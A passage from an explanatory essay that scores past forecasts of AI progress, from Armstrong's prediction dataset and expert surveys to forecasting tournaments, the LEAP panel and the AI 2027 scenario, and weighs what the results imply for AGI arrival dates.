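Armstrong then compared the groups again, using AI Impacts' classification of the people and its edited version of the data. The results are in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
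| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. The clustering survives in every group except "everyone else".

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes other problems with the original dataset. Some of the 95 entries were duplicates, some weren't about general AI, and some were the results of whole surveys. Michie's poll of 67 people, for example, was apparently counted as a single prediction. Removing such entries and adding a few missing ones left about 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030 before and after the cleaning, so about half of these public predictions put human-level AI after 2030.

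The similarity between failed predictions and the rest is also weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if it predicted AI would arrive before 2012, so a 1970 prediction that AI was 60 years away could not be in the failed group. And most of the predictions in the cleaned dataset come from one period of about 20 years, so they can't show that AI has always seemed 20 years away.

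Public statements also tend to give earlier dates for advanced AI than survey answers do, by roughly a decade when AI Impacts compared similar groups. The failures of past public predictions are therefore a stronger reason to doubt new ones than to doubt surveys of researchers.

### Milestones from the surveys of AI researchers

Some of the dates that ESPAI respondents gave for narrower tasks have now passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey in February 2023. He judged that AI could do 10 of them, and estimated that the respondents' forecasts implied about 9.

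He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities. The researchers scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Overall, then, they judged the pace about right for the first six and a half years.

The researchers were less good at judging which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 31% chance, the share that Levermore counted as done, would also have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). That would have required knowing the overall share in advance, so the researchers still deserve credit for judging the pace. Their ordering was better than chance, since Levermore got a worse score of 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, but it was only just good enough to make up for the penalties on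 confident mistakes.

The score depends on a few debatable verdicts. Two days after publishing it, Levermore changed his verdicts on two tasks, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also rounded many probabilities down, which made the researchers' forecasts look worse than they were.

The next table covers some of these tasks and a few from the 2023 survey. It gives the dates at which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance, as Grace and colleagues report them for 2016 and 2023.

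| Survey | Task | 50% date | Outcome | Doubt about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Not done by February 2023 | Few laboratories may have tried |
| 2016 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Done by February 2023 | The task requires the skill, not an actual win |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 | Little |
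| 2016 | Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Done by February 2023 | Little |
| 2016 | Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Almost certainly done since 2023 | The essay must also pass plagiarism detectors |
| 2016 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths contest | 2050 | Very probably done by 2026 | The evidence here comes from a different contest |
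| 2016 | Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Arguable in 2026 | AI may not be able to write the whole paper |
| 2023 | Download and fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | Done by 2026 | AI still does it less well than human teams |
| 2023 | Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 | Arguable by 2025 | The usual test supplies the paper's code and data |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Reportedly done in 2026 | It depends on the proof being correct |

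Levermore gave the verdicts dated February 2023. The verdicts on mathematics draw partly on *Hurtling through 2026*, in which a forecaster grades their own predictions. Several AI systems got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, and by then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. But several people told the forecaster that agents couldn't explain such work well enough to write the paper by themselves.

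In both surveys a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year "if they chose to". A success shows that a task is feasible, but a task that AI hasn't yet done may also be feasible, because those laboratories may not have tried it. *Angry Birds* is a good example, since no large company depends on it. According to *Atari early*, a post about the survey's first results, the website of an *Angry Birds* contest cited the forecast as pressure to do better.

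Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics. Since then, progress has most clearly exceeded forecasts in mathematics, where at least one task probably arrived more than 20 years early, while robotics has lagged behind forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that researchers in 2023 expected truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons to be automated later than researchers in 2016 did.

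The date of HLMI depends on the hardest remaining task, so if AI does mathematics 25 years earlier than forecast but still can't fold laundry, HLMI is no closer. If AGI is defined to leave out physical work, as the LEAP panel defines it, its date depends much more on the kinds of task where researchers have underestimated AI's progress.

### Tournament and panel forecasts

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament predicted AI performance on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the actual outcomes.

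| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more so. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because general improvements in language models helped with all of them, and anyone who underestimated those models would have been wrong on all four questions. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four things would happen, but that calculation assumes the questions were independent.

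The experts' better results on AI also don't prove that they have better judgement about technology. Experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology too, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. The climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts, but both groups may have been optimistic about their own field, and in AI optimism happened to make the forecasts more accurate.

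Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or events that were unlikely to happen.

LEAP's first results are similar to the tournament's. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

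The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implied a doubling every seven months, slower than the recent trend. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Ramez Naam used an extrapolation from capability scores that put the horizon at nearly nine hours by the autumn. If that estimate is roughly right, the experts' forecast was less than half the true value, though METR's measurement in May is firmer evidence than an extrapolation.

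The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, proved too low almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

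The forecast was wrong about the best score, but the error, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, overstates how much AI had improved. The test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so its long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. According to a comment below the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and had solved three between them, so the gain for AI as a whole was from three problems to five.

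A more enthusiastic group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews one-year forecasts from 421 people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
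| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The comparison with the tournament isn't quite fair, though, because its participants had to forecast nearly three years ahead and did so before ChatGPT came out.

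### Dates that came too soon

Few company leaders have forecast AGI by a date that has already passed. Elon Musk is the main exception. Between April 2024 and January 2026, he moved his forecast for AI smarter than any person from 2026 to 2027.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 will probably be the next to miss. At the end of October 2026, AI was still mainly assisting the company's researchers, and it would have to improve very quickly to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields within a few months. Most of the other leaders' dates fall between 2027 and 2031, so it is too early to judge them.

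A forecast that gives a date without a probability is also hard to mark as wrong. In 2024, for example, Dario Amodei said "as early as 2026", but he may have thought the chance was one in ten.

The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to grade because it contains many specific numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of each measure with the scenario and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, a preliminary analysis of newer data raised the estimate to about 75%.

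The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters had meant to predict, but only 0.66 times as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error.

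Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depends on choices they made, such as how to average. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, so their grading doesn't seem biased in their own favor.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a later range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. So even at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, the scenario leads to superintelligence by around 2030, as long as its account of what happens after 2025 is right, which the grading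 doesn't test.

### What the scores imply about arrival dates

If experts keep underestimating AI, it is reasonable to conclude that their dates for AGI are too late. How much too late depends on how progress on benchmarks carries over to whole jobs.

Suppose a panelist in 2026 expects AGI in 2050 because she thinks AI will take 6 years to master the benchmarks and another 18 to learn everything else that jobs require. She then finds that AI is mastering the benchmarks three times as fast as she expected.

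| What she concludes | New date for AGI |
|---|---|
| The other obstacles will take until 2050 anyway | 2050 |
| Only the benchmark stage will be shorter | 2046 |
| Everything will happen three times as fast | 2034 |

All three dates are after 2030. To expect AGI in 2030, she would have to conclude that she had overestimated the whole wait by a factor of six. Even large errors in her benchmark forecasts would not necessarily justify that conclusion.

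The evidence is mixed on whether benchmark progress carries over to real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, which involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. The problem is clearest with time horizons, which kept pace with the *AI 2027* forecast on METR's tasks, although Naam found that forecast more than 100 times too high for real work at OpenAI.

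Revenue is the best evidence on the other side, because companies don't usually buy AI just because it scores well on benchmarks. The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised a typical optimistic forecast only to about $19 billion. AI was therefore becoming useful faster than even these enthusiasts expected. But customers will pay for help with part of a job, so high revenue doesn't show that AI can do the whole job.

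Forecasters' short-term records have so far not helped in choosing between early and late dates. Among the AI Digest forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later had about equally good short-term records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy likewise had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. That result is about risks rather than arrival dates, but it gives no reason to expect accurate forecasters to favour early or late dates.

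This makes sense if people disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects it to take several decades. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Two people like this could make the same forecasts for every benchmark, be equally accurate, and still disagree by 20 years about when AGI will arrive.

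Nobody has yet scored a probability forecast of AGI's arrival. One of the first chances will come in 2030, the deadline for a question in the 2022 tournament about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have, and the AI specialists gave 9%.

| Outcome by 2030 | Superforecasters' penalty | AI specialists' penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom hasn't affirmed AGI | 0.0001 | 0.0081 |
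| Bostrom has affirmed AGI | 0.98 | 0.83 |

If he hasn't, the result will barely favour either group, because the superforecasters thought that outcome 99% likely and the specialists 91%. If he has, the result will strongly favour the specialists, who thought it nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. The question can therefore provide strong evidence about whom to trust only if AGI arrives early.
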